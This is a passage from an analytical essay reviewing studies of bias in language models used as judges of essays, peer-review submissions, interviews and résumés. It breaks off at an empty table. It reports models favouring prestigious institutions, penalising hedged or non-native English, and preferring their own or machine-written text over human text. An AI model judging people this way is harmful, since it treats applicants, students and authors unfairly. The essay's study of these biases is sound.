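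In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) examined three dimensions of the prompt and found that models differ in how sensitive they are to them. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so a school that changes models needs to check its prompt again.

### Agreement without further training

Mathew and colleagues found much lower agreement than the 0.60 that Kucia and colleagues found. On two sets of essays from the original ASAP collection, the two human raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, but no model exceeded 0.30 with either rater. The best result on DREsS was 0.34. The two teams used different essays, prompts and model versions, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.30 doesn't measure a difference in ability. Both teams used models from 2025 or earlier.

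Much of the disagreement was again about the level of the scores. Llama 3 had a QWK of 0.30 on the first set but a correlation of 0.57. On a scale from 1 to 6, its scores were off by 1.25 points on average, while the two human raters differed by 0.35. Adding two marked examples or the pupil's school year to the prompt sometimes helped a little.

Scorers built on chosen features can still reproduce human marks better than language models do. Kim and colleagues compared ChatGPT with four algorithms that learned from human-scored essays, on 2,687 essays about iPads in schools and 1,800 about censorship in libraries. ChatGPT did well at classifying a writer's position, but the algorithms consistently predicted the quality scores better. This is to be expected, because they had learned from the raters' own marks how much weight the raters gave each feature. They would also learn to overvalue length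 if the raters did, so their closer match to human scores doesn't mean they judge writing better in any other sense.

### High agreement with different weights

Two judges can agree closely and still reward different things. Suppose that a teacher's score is 0.8 times content plus 0.2 times language, and a model's score has these weights reversed. Both qualities have a standard deviation of one point, and their correlation across the essays is 0.7. The correlation between the two judges' scores is then

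(0.32 + 0.68 × 0.7) / (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.7) ≈ 0.88.

That correlation is higher than the 0.72 between the human raters in Mathew and colleagues' study, even though the teacher gives most weight to content and the model to language. If content and language quality were unrelated, the correlation would fall to 0.47.

The difference matters for a pupil whose content is 1.5 points above average and whose language is one point below, as may be true of many who write in a second language. The teacher's score for this pupil is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, or one point above average. The model's score is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5, or half a point below average. Such pupils are rare in this invented group, so they hardly affect the overall agreement. A tester should look for essays like theirs and report agreement on them separately.

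Models can also give similar scores by applying a standard that human raters don't share. In several cases, Mathew and colleagues found that scores from models of the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, correlated more strongly with each other than with the human raters' scores. A school that uses one such model to check another's grading may only be confirming that the two models have the same standard.

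### Editing one feature at a time

Huang and colleagues' study of what happens inside models shows a good way to make controlled edits. They took 26 highly rated answers from an English test for Taiwanese university students. For each answer, they had Llama 3.3 write one worse version per criterion in that part of the test, which produced 104 versions. Each prompt included the official description of weak work on one criterion. They told the model to preserve the meaning and all other qualities and to keep the length within 10% of the original. Two trained raters, working separately, then compared each version with its original, and both correctly named the weakened criterion every time.

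The same procedure would test the preference for grammar. A tester would give a model and human raters the original essay, a version with worse grammar, and a version with a weaker argument. The ratio between the two score drops shows how much each judge values grammar relative to argument, regardless of how generous the judge is overall. The two edits should be comparably severe, because a judge will deduct more for ten grammar mistakes than for one slightly weaker reason.

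Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, used similar edits to compare types of scorer. Models like BERT, an earlier language model, responded mainly to features of individual sentences. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 responded to accuracy and the complexity of the language, and also to organisation. Wang and colleagues note that current scoring methods agree well with human raters, but measuring agreement alone wouldn't have revealed this difference.

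Even careful edits can change more than the tester intended. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the version with worse spelling and punctuation also lost the capital letters at the start of sentences, which a judge might count as a grammar fault. The raters confirmed they could recognise the intended fault, but this doesn't prove that nothing else had changed. A tester can reduce the problem by measuring the edited essays again with the software used for the regression and discarding any pair in which a second feature has changed.

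## Affiliation, first language and culture as signals of quality

An author's university, or the phrasing of someone who learned English late, may correlate with the quality of the work, unlike a first name chosen at random. A gap between groups therefore doesn't by itself prove that the judge is wrong. Testers can replace the university on a paper and keep the text, but first language and culture show in the text itself, so testing their effect requires comparing groups of real writers or speakers.

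### Origin as evidence

A reviewer of the paper on scheduling trains can't rerun its experiments, so her reading measures its quality imperfectly. If one university's papers have been better on average than another's, she will make smaller errors overall by moving each estimate towards the university's average:

estimate = λ × (quality as read) + (1 − λ) × (average for the university)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of her reading. If λ is 0.8 and the averages of two universities are half a point apart, two identical papers, one from each, get estimates that differ by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

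The objection is that a journal asks the reviewer to judge the paper. An author at the weaker university loses 0.1 points because of what her colleagues wrote, regardless of what is in her own paper. The averages also depend partly on earlier judgments, since recognition brings money and time for research. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage the Matthew effect.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the text is identical, affiliation carries no further information about the work, so a model that responds to it is using a marker of status. That is true within its experiment, which assigned affiliations at random. But the model isn't given this information, and the formula produces different estimates for identical texts whenever λ is below 1. Swapping affiliations therefore measures how much weight the model gives them, but not whether that weight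 would improve predictions about real papers. Testing that would require comparing the weight with real differences in quality between institutions, and checking that the weight shrinks when the model reads a full paper instead of an abstract.

### Ten papers with randomly assigned authors

Howell and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assess ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. They paired each article with every combination of 40 invented authors and four universities: Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State, and California State University, Stanislaus. The last two are less prestigious public universities in the same two states as Harvard and Stanford, which kept the region roughly constant. They ran each combination 50 times, and also ran each article 50 times without an author. Separate prompts asked for an editor's score from 1 to 100, an editor's decision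 on whether to reject the article without review, and a reviewer's score, comments and recommendation, which produced 402,500 responses in total.

A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. A paper that would otherwise score 80 would lose about 0.8 points from the editor and 0.4 from the reviewer. The editor's penalty was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. All three remained significant after Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding among many tests. The reviewer's penalty remained significant only in the physical sciences. Each field had only three or four articles, so the differences between fields may only reflect differences between individual articles.

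Gender and race changed the quality scores by at most 0.3% overall. Relative to men, women did worse at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in reviewer scores and 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. Both differences remained statistically significant after correction.

The abstract leads with a different figure, that showing the author's identity cut the reviewer's recommendations to reject by about a quarter, or 1.7 percentage points. In the regression, this is the difference between papers shown without an author and those by a White man at Harvard or Stanford. For a White man at one of the other two universities, the reduction is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2 points, and the editor's score for his paper is still about 0.3% higher than for one with no author. Compared with blind review, the model therefore favoured named authors slightly and those at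 famous universities more, and didn't penalize less prestigious universities.

Even the 1.7 points are uncertain. The model recommended rejection in 8.2% of the 500 blind runs (41 cases), and a rate estimated from that many runs has a standard error of about one point. The published standard error of 0.35 points is probably too small, because the researchers calculated it by grouping runs by author name, which puts all the blind runs in one group.

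Howell and colleagues also looked for the source of the preference by having another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same names, fields and universities. Their regressions imply that CVs for the less prestigious universities listed about 37% as many publications and 26% as many citations as those for the more prestigious ones. They were also far less likely to include tenure, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. GPT-4o-mini may not share these associations, since a different model wrote the CVs. If it does, its use of prestige is hard to defend as good prediction, because some of what it associates with prestige is false.

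### Nine models and reviews that mention the university

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each model rated every paper from 1 to 10 with the paper attributed to each of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the universities of Lagos and Rostock. The researchers then compared every version from a highly ranked institution with every version from a lower-ranked one. The table shows results for five of the models on the accepted papers.

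| Model | Higher rating for the highly ranked institution | Higher rating for the lower-ranked institution | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models leaned towards the highly ranked institutions, though the rating usually didn't change. For seven of the models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated a decimal rating, weighting each possible score by the probability the model gave it. On this measure, Ministral favoured highly ranked institutions in 68.6% of comparisons and lower-ranked ones in 26.6%. The researchers describe this as a much stronger bias hidden behind the whole-number ratings.

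However, decimals mainly break ties. Excluding ties, highly ranked institutions won 74% of Ministral's whole-number comparisons (4.3 out of 5.8) and 72% of its decimal comparisons (68.6 out of 95.2). A win by 0.01 points also counts as much as a win by a full point. The decimal ratings therefore show that the preference extends to papers whose whole-number rating stayed the same, but not that it is stronger.

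The researchers tested whether affiliation could change decisions by setting an acceptance threshold based on ratings made without author information. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's decision changed from acceptance to rejection for 17.5% of papers when they added a lower-ranked affiliation, and for 10.3% when they added a highly ranked one. Because even a highly ranked affiliation led to some rejections, only the difference of about 7 points can be due to the institution's rank.

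Other signs of status had larger effects in many models. In at least a fifth of comparisons, each model rated an author with 100 publications in top venues above one with none, and the reverse was rare. A publication record is more direct evidence of ability than an employer's name, but it isn't evidence about the paper under review.

Some reviews mentioned the institution. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints." Another review included "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." A few gave authors from less-known institutions the benefit of the doubt and a slightly higher rating. These comments are more revealing than the neutral-sounding justifications that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. But affiliation may still affect reviews that don't mention it. Gemini never mentioned a highly ranked institution,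 yet it had the largest gap in whole-number ratings.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues' design doesn't fully separate prestige from nationality. They matched authors' names to the institution's country, so changing MIT to Lagos also changes the country and the name. They could separate the two by comparing institutions within one country, such as the Technical University of Munich with Rostock, or Tsinghua with Henan. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a factorial design that crosses prestige with country to separate them. Another of its experiments crosses institutional prestige with journal prestige, and the journal was the dominant signal.

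*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no effect of author identity on review scores, but its results conflict with these audits less than that conclusion suggests. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average of 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones, and Pixtral-Large gave them 7.13 and 7.08. These differences are 0.7% to 0.8% of the score, about the same size as the penalties that Howell and colleagues found, who had enough data to detect them (80,500 responses per question). The models were also no less likely to notice errors in flawed papers when the authors were prestigious.

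### Hiding authors from human reviewers

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper but authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review hides both. Howell and colleagues cite Rebecca Blank's (1991) randomized trial at the *American Economic Review* as evidence that hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors at highly ranked institutions. They also cite Tomkins and colleagues (2017), who compared the two systems and found that papers from prestigious institutions received better evaluations for reasons other than quality. But Nielsen and colleagues (2021), cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found only weak evidence of bias by country or institution when human reviewers assessed abstracts.

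Trials of anonymous review measure something slightly different from audits that swap the author details on a paper. In a trial, a journal compares acceptance rates for real submissions with and without their true author names and affiliations. If reviewers accept fewer papers from famous universities when they can't see the affiliation, they were using it when they could, perhaps partly as accurate evidence of quality. An audit with invented authors removes the link between affiliation and quality, so it measures only the response to the label.

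Howell and colleagues did not have people review the same ten articles, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o-mini is more or less sensitive to prestige than human reviewers. They recommend giving the model and human reviewers the same anonymised submissions with the same assigned identities. Until someone does this, the audits support the claim that the model is biased, but not the claim that it would make peer review more biased.

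### First language at equal human scores

Because changing a writer's first language would mean rewriting the essay, testers compare essays that human raters scored equally and check whether the model scores one first-language group higher. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) did this with 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, using 1,100 essays from each of 11 first-language groups. The model, Google's Gemma-3-27B further trained on 480 human-scored essays, gave scores from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The public data give the human scores only as low, medium or high bands, and the model matched the human band for 77.8% of essays.

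A common measure for such comparisons is the standardized mean difference:

SMD = (average model score − average human score) / standard deviation

If the three bands count as 1, 2 and 3, the human average across all the essays is 2.237, the model's is 2.228 and the standard deviation is about 0.61. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is −0.009 / 0.61 ≈ −0.01, so overall the model graded about as strictly as the humans.

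However, the model gave a higher band to many essays that human raters had placed in the low band. It did so more often for writers with a European first language (German, French, Italian or Spanish) than for speakers of Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

| Writers of low-band essays | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Model's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European languages | 155 | 164 | 2 | 1.52 | 1 |
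| East Asian languages | 330 | 170 | 0 | 1.34 | 1 |

The model scored essays higher than human raters did, by 0.52 bands for the European group and 0.34 for the East Asian group. Some increase was inevitable because an essay in the lowest band can only move up, so the 0.18-band difference between the groups is more informative. The standard deviation of the model's bands within each group is about 0.49, which gives a standardized difference of 0.18 / 0.49 ≈ 0.37.

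On the model's own scale, the European group scored higher in every band, by 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. German speakers had the largest advantage, and Korean and Japanese speakers the largest disadvantage. Gayed found no sign that the extra training had caused this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays (56 and 52), but the model scored the Korean group below average for its band and the Spanish group above average. An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which Gayed discusses, also found that a version of GPT-3.5 scored German speakers most leniently, with a standardised mean difference of +0.29.

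The model tended to score the East Asian group's essays lower, which explains why it matched the human band more often for their low-band essays but less often for their high-band essays. Scoring accuracy alone would have obscured this pattern. Quadratic weighted kappa can also mislead. It was 0.53 for German speakers and 0.71 for Turkish speakers, although the model matched the human band for similar shares of their essays (76.5% and 79.8%). Most German speakers' essays were in the high band, and kappa tends to be lower when scores vary little.

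### Equal scores and unequal essays

Gayed leaves open whether the gap is bias. Each band covers three human scores, and European writers may have scored nearer the top of each band. A rough calculation from the published counts, assuming bell-shaped distributions, suggests this would explain about 0.09 of the 0.33-point gap in the medium band and up to 0.2 of the 0.30-point gap in the high band, but only 0.02 of the 0.21-point gap in the low band. The low band is therefore the best evidence that the model and the human raters treated the groups differently.

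Errors in the human scores could explain some of the rest. By the same calculation, the European group's average was about half a point higher. If the human scores have an assumed reliability of 0.8, the formula used for the paper reviewer implies that, among essays with the same human score, those by European writers deserve about 0.1 points more on average. An accurate model would give them those extra points. The original scores, or a second set of human ratings, would allow a better test.

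The method also depends on the human raters being fair. Suppose raters take half a point off Korean speakers' essays for unfamiliar but correct phrasing. A model that learned to do the same would have an SMD of zero for this group, while a model that judged the essays fairly would have a positive SMD and look too lenient. Gayed's model learned from human scores, so the comparison cannot show any bias it shares with the raters. An SMD measures how differently a model and its human raters score a group, so it is evidence of unfairness only if there is separate reason to trust the raters.

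A tester can get some of that evidence by editing the text, for example by replacing phrasing typical of Korean speakers with more usual English while leaving the argument and the number of errors unchanged. If the model's score rises, the phrasing affected it, whatever the original raters thought. Raters from several language backgrounds could then decide whether the phrasing should count under the rubric.

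### Interviews from India and the UK

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score transcripts of video interviews with 99 Indian and 95 UK-based job seekers, after replacing identifying details such as names and cities with placeholders. Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, general impression and storytelling. On scales from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for Indian candidates and between 2.75 and 3.25 for UK candidates.

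Rao and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which counts how often a member of one group outscores a member of the other. For hireability under GPT-4o, the Indian candidate scored higher in 2,284.5 of the 9,405 possible pairs (99 × 95), with ties counted as half, so the UK candidate scored higher in about 76%. Under Gemini, the UK candidate scored higher in about 80%. For self-promotion, the UK candidate's advantage was smaller under GPT-4o (61%) and not significant under Gemini (53%).

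When the researchers controlled for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and words that signal doubt or confidence, UK candidates still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign of preferences for Western styles of communication, but they didn't compare transcripts with equal human scores, so we don't know whether recruiters would have rated the interviews equally. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK sample was 30 or older and may have had more work experience to discuss. Comparing only students in their early twenties would remove some of these differences. The UK participants also spoke English as a first language. Software transcribed the recordings, and such software can make more errors with non-Western accents.

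In another experiment, Rao and colleagues put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest different genders, regions and castes. GPT-4o's scores showed no effect of region or caste, and small effects of gender disappeared in follow-up comparisons. The gap between Indian and UK candidates had appeared in transcripts without names, so its cause was in the answers.

### What blind review removes and leaves

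Blind review removes the direct effect of the author line. Howell and colleagues recommend it over instructions to be fair, which they consider unreliable, and note that software can enforce it because a model has access only to the text it is given. If affiliation does carry useful information, blinding removes that too, but a journal may accept the loss so that each paper is judged on its content.

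A model can sometimes infer who wrote a paper even after the names are removed. Before their main experiment, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could still name who wrote six of the ten articles they had anonymised. The model had no internet access and the articles were published after its training data ended, but earlier drafts and press coverage had appeared before then. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts until it no longer recognised the authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) also finds that models can narrow down who wrote an anonymised paper, more easily in some fields than in others. Human reviewers often recognise senior, well-established authors, but an author's prominence didn't explain how well the models did.

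*Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias* found that GPT-4o could, to some extent, infer students' gender and first-language background from a collection of more than 25,000 essays. A model may deduct points for a sentence pattern common among Korean speakers even if it never identifies the writer's first language.

A journal can test its blinding by asking the model, in a separate request, to guess who wrote each anonymised paper and at which institution. If the model is often right, the journal can reword the title and abstract, as Howell and colleagues did, and compare the scores before and after. Removing the name from a school essay still leaves the writer's English, so the school has to decide which features of that English its rubric is meant to assess.

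## Rewriting the same content to be longer, more confident or machine-written

Anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a text, which is easier than changing the English they grew up with. A rewriting test measures how much this affects the score. The tester keeps the substance (S) fixed, changes the presentation (P) or the author (A), and compares the scores.

### Making two versions of one text

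Suppose Marie's profile begins "One year as a web developer, one finished project, fairly comfortable with NestJS." A model might turn this into "Results-driven web developer with proven expertise in NestJS." The new version sounds better, but it also makes a bigger claim and omits that she has only one year's experience. If it scores higher, the tester can't tell whether the judge rewarded the style or the claim, so a sound test takes several steps.

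1. List every fact and claim in the original.
2. Rewrite the text to change one thing, such as its length or tone, and keep every item on the list.
3. Have two people check each version against the list, working separately. Discard any pair in which a claim appeared, vanished or grew stronger.
4. Ask other people, who don't know which version is which, to choose the better-written one.
5. Have the model score each version in a separate request, or compare the two in both orders.
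6. Repeat some requests unchanged to see how much the scores vary on their own.

The fourth step is necessary because a rewrite that keeps every fact can still be clearer and may then deserve a higher score.

When a model chooses between an original and its rewrite, the simplest measure is its net preference, which is the share of pairs in which it picks the rewrite minus the share in which it picks the original. A model that picks the rewrite in 70 of 100 pairs and the original in 30 has a net preference of 40 percentage points.

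### Hedged and confident interview answers

Hedges are expressions such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of" that soften a claim. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested their effect with 100 questions from software engineering interviews, each with a hedged and a confident version of the same answer. Seven models scored the answers from 1 to 5, using a written description of each level. Each model scored 20 simulated interviews with only hedged answers and 20 with only confident ones, with ten questions per interview.

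Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, a gap of 0.67 points. The paper reports this as a 25.6% reduction, which is close to the gap as a share of the hedged score. As a share of the confident score, the reduction is about 20%. All seven models scored hedged answers lower, by 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model and 1.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper gives two gaps for Microsoft's Phi-4, 1.03 and 0.53, and only the smaller one fits the overall average.

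Each model then read its own ratings and decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance. Candidates who hedged received the two less favourable decisions more often, although the paper shows this only in a chart and doesn't give the numbers. A score of 3 meant that an answer met the requirements, and for six of the seven models the two averages fell on opposite sides of 3. The decisions aren't independent evidence of a penalty, because the models had already seen the ratings.

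The researchers read each pair and judged the content to be equivalent, but some of their published examples differ in more than tone. When asked about handling several projects, the hedging candidate tries to prioritise by urgency and impact. The confident one also uses task-management tools and sets aside time for each project, and a judge could reasonably give credit for that. In a sample of the models' explanations, the researchers found complaints about missing detail for 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. They take the similar counts as a sign that both kinds of answer were equally detailed, but the hedged answers may have contained slightly less detail. The 0.67-point difference therefore probably overstates the effect of tone.

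Kharchenko and colleagues chose to study hedging because women do it more than men. In the job interviews they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. A penalty for hedging would therefore disadvantage women, but probably by much less than 0.67 points, the gap between answers written to include hedges and answers written to avoid them.

They also tested answers without articles ("the" and "a"), which speakers of some languages tend to leave out in English. For four of the seven models, the scores differed significantly from those for the standard versions. The paper reports only p-values for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

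### Padding and completeness

Longer student essays usually have more content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated length from content with two sets of answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. The first set paired 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, with longer versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The second set paired 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. The table shows net preferences in points, with a plus sign where the longer version was preferred.

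| Judge | Padding, basic prompt | Padding, step-by-step reasoning | Padding, reasoning and rubric | Chose complete over cut answer, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +46 | +56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | +32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | +36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | +28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | +14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, three models favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones by a net six pairs out of 50. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, Claude's preference disappeared and GPT-4o clearly favoured longer answers. The third prompt's rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which a padded answer can appear to have.

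According to Soumik, the cut answers show that the preference for longer answers isn't just about length. That doesn't follow for Llama or the two Gemini models, because a judge that only counted words would also choose every complete answer. The cut answers are more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which didn't reward padding with the basic prompt but still chose complete answers over cut ones. Pairing a short, complete answer with a longer, incomplete one could test the other three models.

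It is also unclear how much of the added text was padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 50 pairs, and in 16 of them the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik classified the answers by their actual length. Elaboration without new facts can make an answer easier to follow, so some readers might prefer it too.

Soumik compared the models with people on formatting, but not on length. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, saw 30 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a way of adding headings, bullet points and bold text. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so the 57% is a rough baseline for judging the models' preferences.

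### Résumé summaries judged by the model that wrote them

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested language models for self-preference, the tendency to rate their own text above text of equal quality by a person or another model. The figures here come from the June 2026 version, which the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) describes as a working paper.

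Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 real résumés written before language models were widely used. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had nine models each write a new one from the remaining sections. Each model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job description.

The paper measured self-preference in two ways. The first, statistical parity bias, is the net preference defined above. Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points. The paper describes these models as "between 26% and 98% more likely" to choose their own text, which understates the result, because a model with a net preference of 98 points picks its own summary in 99 of 100 pairs, or 99 times as often as the human one.

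The second measure, equal opportunity bias, takes quality into account. Suppose people read 100 pairs of summaries and prefer the model's in 60 and the human one in 40. The model agrees with them in 57 of the 60 (95%), but in only 8 of the 40 (20%). The bias is 95 − 20 = 75 percentage points. A judge that disagreed with people at the same rate in both groups would have a bias of zero, even if that rate were high.

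Since people can't read every pair, Xu and colleagues also estimated this bias by regression. They predicted each choice from who wrote the summary and from measurable features of the text, including its length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the weight on authorship, the expected net preference between two summaries with identical features is

(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1).

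GPT-4o's bias towards its own summaries was 82 points (a β of about 2.3), meaning it chose its own summary in 91 pairs out of 100. The five largest models had biases between 67 and 82 points. Mistral 7B had a bias of 28 points, Llama 3.2 3B had 11.6, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, didn't favour its own text. An October 2025 abstract by Xu and colleagues gives a range of 68% to 92%, so anyone citing the study should specify the version.

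### Whether the new summaries were better

The regression controls for features that software can count, but not for whether a summary is clear or picks out the candidate's most impressive achievements. The original summaries also ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 32 or fewer, while the models were asked to write between 32 and 84. A judge has good reason to prefer a full summary to one of three words, and the regression can correct for this only if its equation describes the effect of length accurately.

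The models could also draw on the whole résumé for their summaries, whereas a person may have mentioned an achievement only in the work-history section. The two summaries of the same candidate may therefore have contained different information.

As a more direct check, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 human annotators, three for each of six comparisons. Each read 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators had preferred the human ones. This is the study's best evidence that writing quality doesn't fully explain the preference.

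The same check was too imprecise to settle the comparisons between models. Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o's summaries was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47. By the usual formula for the minimum detectable effect, that comparison could reliably detect only a bias of about 49 points or more.

In a second experiment, the models revised the existing summary instead of writing a new one. Most still favoured their own versions, generally by smaller margins, though some preferences exceeded 90 points. This design keeps the substance more constant, but the models had instructions to improve the clarity and wording, so their versions were also more likely to be better.

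### A preference for its own text or for any model's

Each judge compared human writing only with its own text. GPT-4o might have preferred DeepSeek's summary to the human one just as strongly, so what the paper calls self-preference could be a preference for machine-written prose in general.

The comparisons between models help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the net preference for the first-named model's summaries before controlling for quality.

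| Summaries compared | The first model judges | The second model judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 over GPT-4o | +28 | +39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +7 |
| GPT-4o over Llama 3.3 70B | +45 | −2 |

If each model favoured its own text, the first number in each row should be higher than the second, but in the top row it is lower. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries by a wider margin than DeepSeek did, so both models probably judged them better by some common standard. The other two rows could reflect self-preference, but they could also reflect a Llama judge that barely distinguishes between the models' summaries.

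After the controls for quality, DeepSeek still favoured its own text by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's. GPT-4o and Llama showed little or no self-preference. The evidence that models favour their own text over another model's is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they favour machine-written text over human text. If models favour machine-written text in general, any good model will help an applicant, but if they favour their own, the applicant has to guess which model the employer uses.

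Xu and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own writing. They cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models better at recognising their own output also preferred it more. The résumé experiment doesn't test recognition, and a model could also favour familiar phrasing without identifying the author.

### The effect on a shortlist

To estimate how the preference would affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each simulation, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B picked four résumés from a pool of ten. The pool held two versions of each of five candidates' résumés, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the model doing the picking. A model with no preference would pick two of each kind on average.

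The paper reports that candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Taken literally, the 60% figure means that machine-written summaries took about 2.5 of the four shortlist places and human ones took 1.5. But elsewhere the paper uses the same wording for a difference in percentage points. If it does so here, the split was 3.5 to 0.5.

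Each candidate competes against a twin who differs only in the summary. Forced choices between equal candidates exaggerate effects, so the simulation probably does too. The researchers say the twin design effectively controls for quality, but it controls only for the candidates' qualifications, not for how well the summaries are written.

### Research papers written by a model

For *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 human papers submitted to the ICLR conference and had DeepSeek models write 100 more from the same keywords. Their review system, based on DeepSeek-R1, gave the model-written papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and the human ones 5.94. In pairs of papers on the same keywords, the model's paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human's in 26%. With an acceptance threshold of 6, this small difference in averages led the system to accept 78% of the model-written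 papers but only 49% of the human ones.

Papers with the same keywords can report entirely different research, so this was not a rewriting test. The model-written papers reported predicted results, because the writing system skipped the experiments to save time. Fluent descriptions of these predictions were enough to outscore most of the human papers.

GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern when used as reviewers instead. DeepSeek models had written the papers, so self-preference can't explain those results. They again suggest a more general preference for machine-written text.

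Li and colleagues then showed people the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps, in which the model-written papers averaged 6.5 and the human ones 5.68. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the model's in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. That split could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that people prefer human papers. It is better evidence that they don't share the review system's preference for the model's papers, even in the pairs where that preference was strongest. But the widest gaps are also where the system is most likely to have made a mistake, so people might have agreed with it more often if they had seen all 100 pairs.

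In the study's closest equivalent to a rewriting test, a model polished human papers one paragraph at a time, changing the phrasing but preserving the content. With 40% polishing, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point increase is nearly as large as the original 0.28-point gap between human and model-written papers. Clearer writing may explain part of the increase, which human readers could check by comparing the two versions.

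Li and colleagues also revised the rejected papers in response to the system's reviews. Scores rose by 0.36 points for human papers and 0.30 for model-written ones. Some of this increase would probably have occurred without revision, because a group of papers chosen for low scores includes some that scored low by chance. Resubmitting unchanged copies would show how large this effect is. Part of the improvement was real, however, since people found that the revisions had reduced 81 of the 174 problems that changes to the text could fix.

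To explain the preference, Li and colleagues looked at features of the writing. The model-written papers were shorter than the human ones, so a preference for longer papers doesn't explain the result. Their vocabulary was also more varied, with distinct words making up 43% of the text, compared with 26% in the human papers. This percentage partly reflects length, because common words repeat more as a text gets longer. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, such as those about risks and attacks, tended to score lower, while model-written papers with more such words scored higher. Li and colleagues attribute this to the human papers' more negative framing. Rewriting the same abstracts in a more positive tone would test that explanation.

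### Reducing the effect of style

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce self-preference. One was to tell the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and focus on the quality of the content. The other was to take a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models. The table shows the preference for the judge's own summaries over human ones, in points, after controlling for quality.

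| Judge | Original prompt | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
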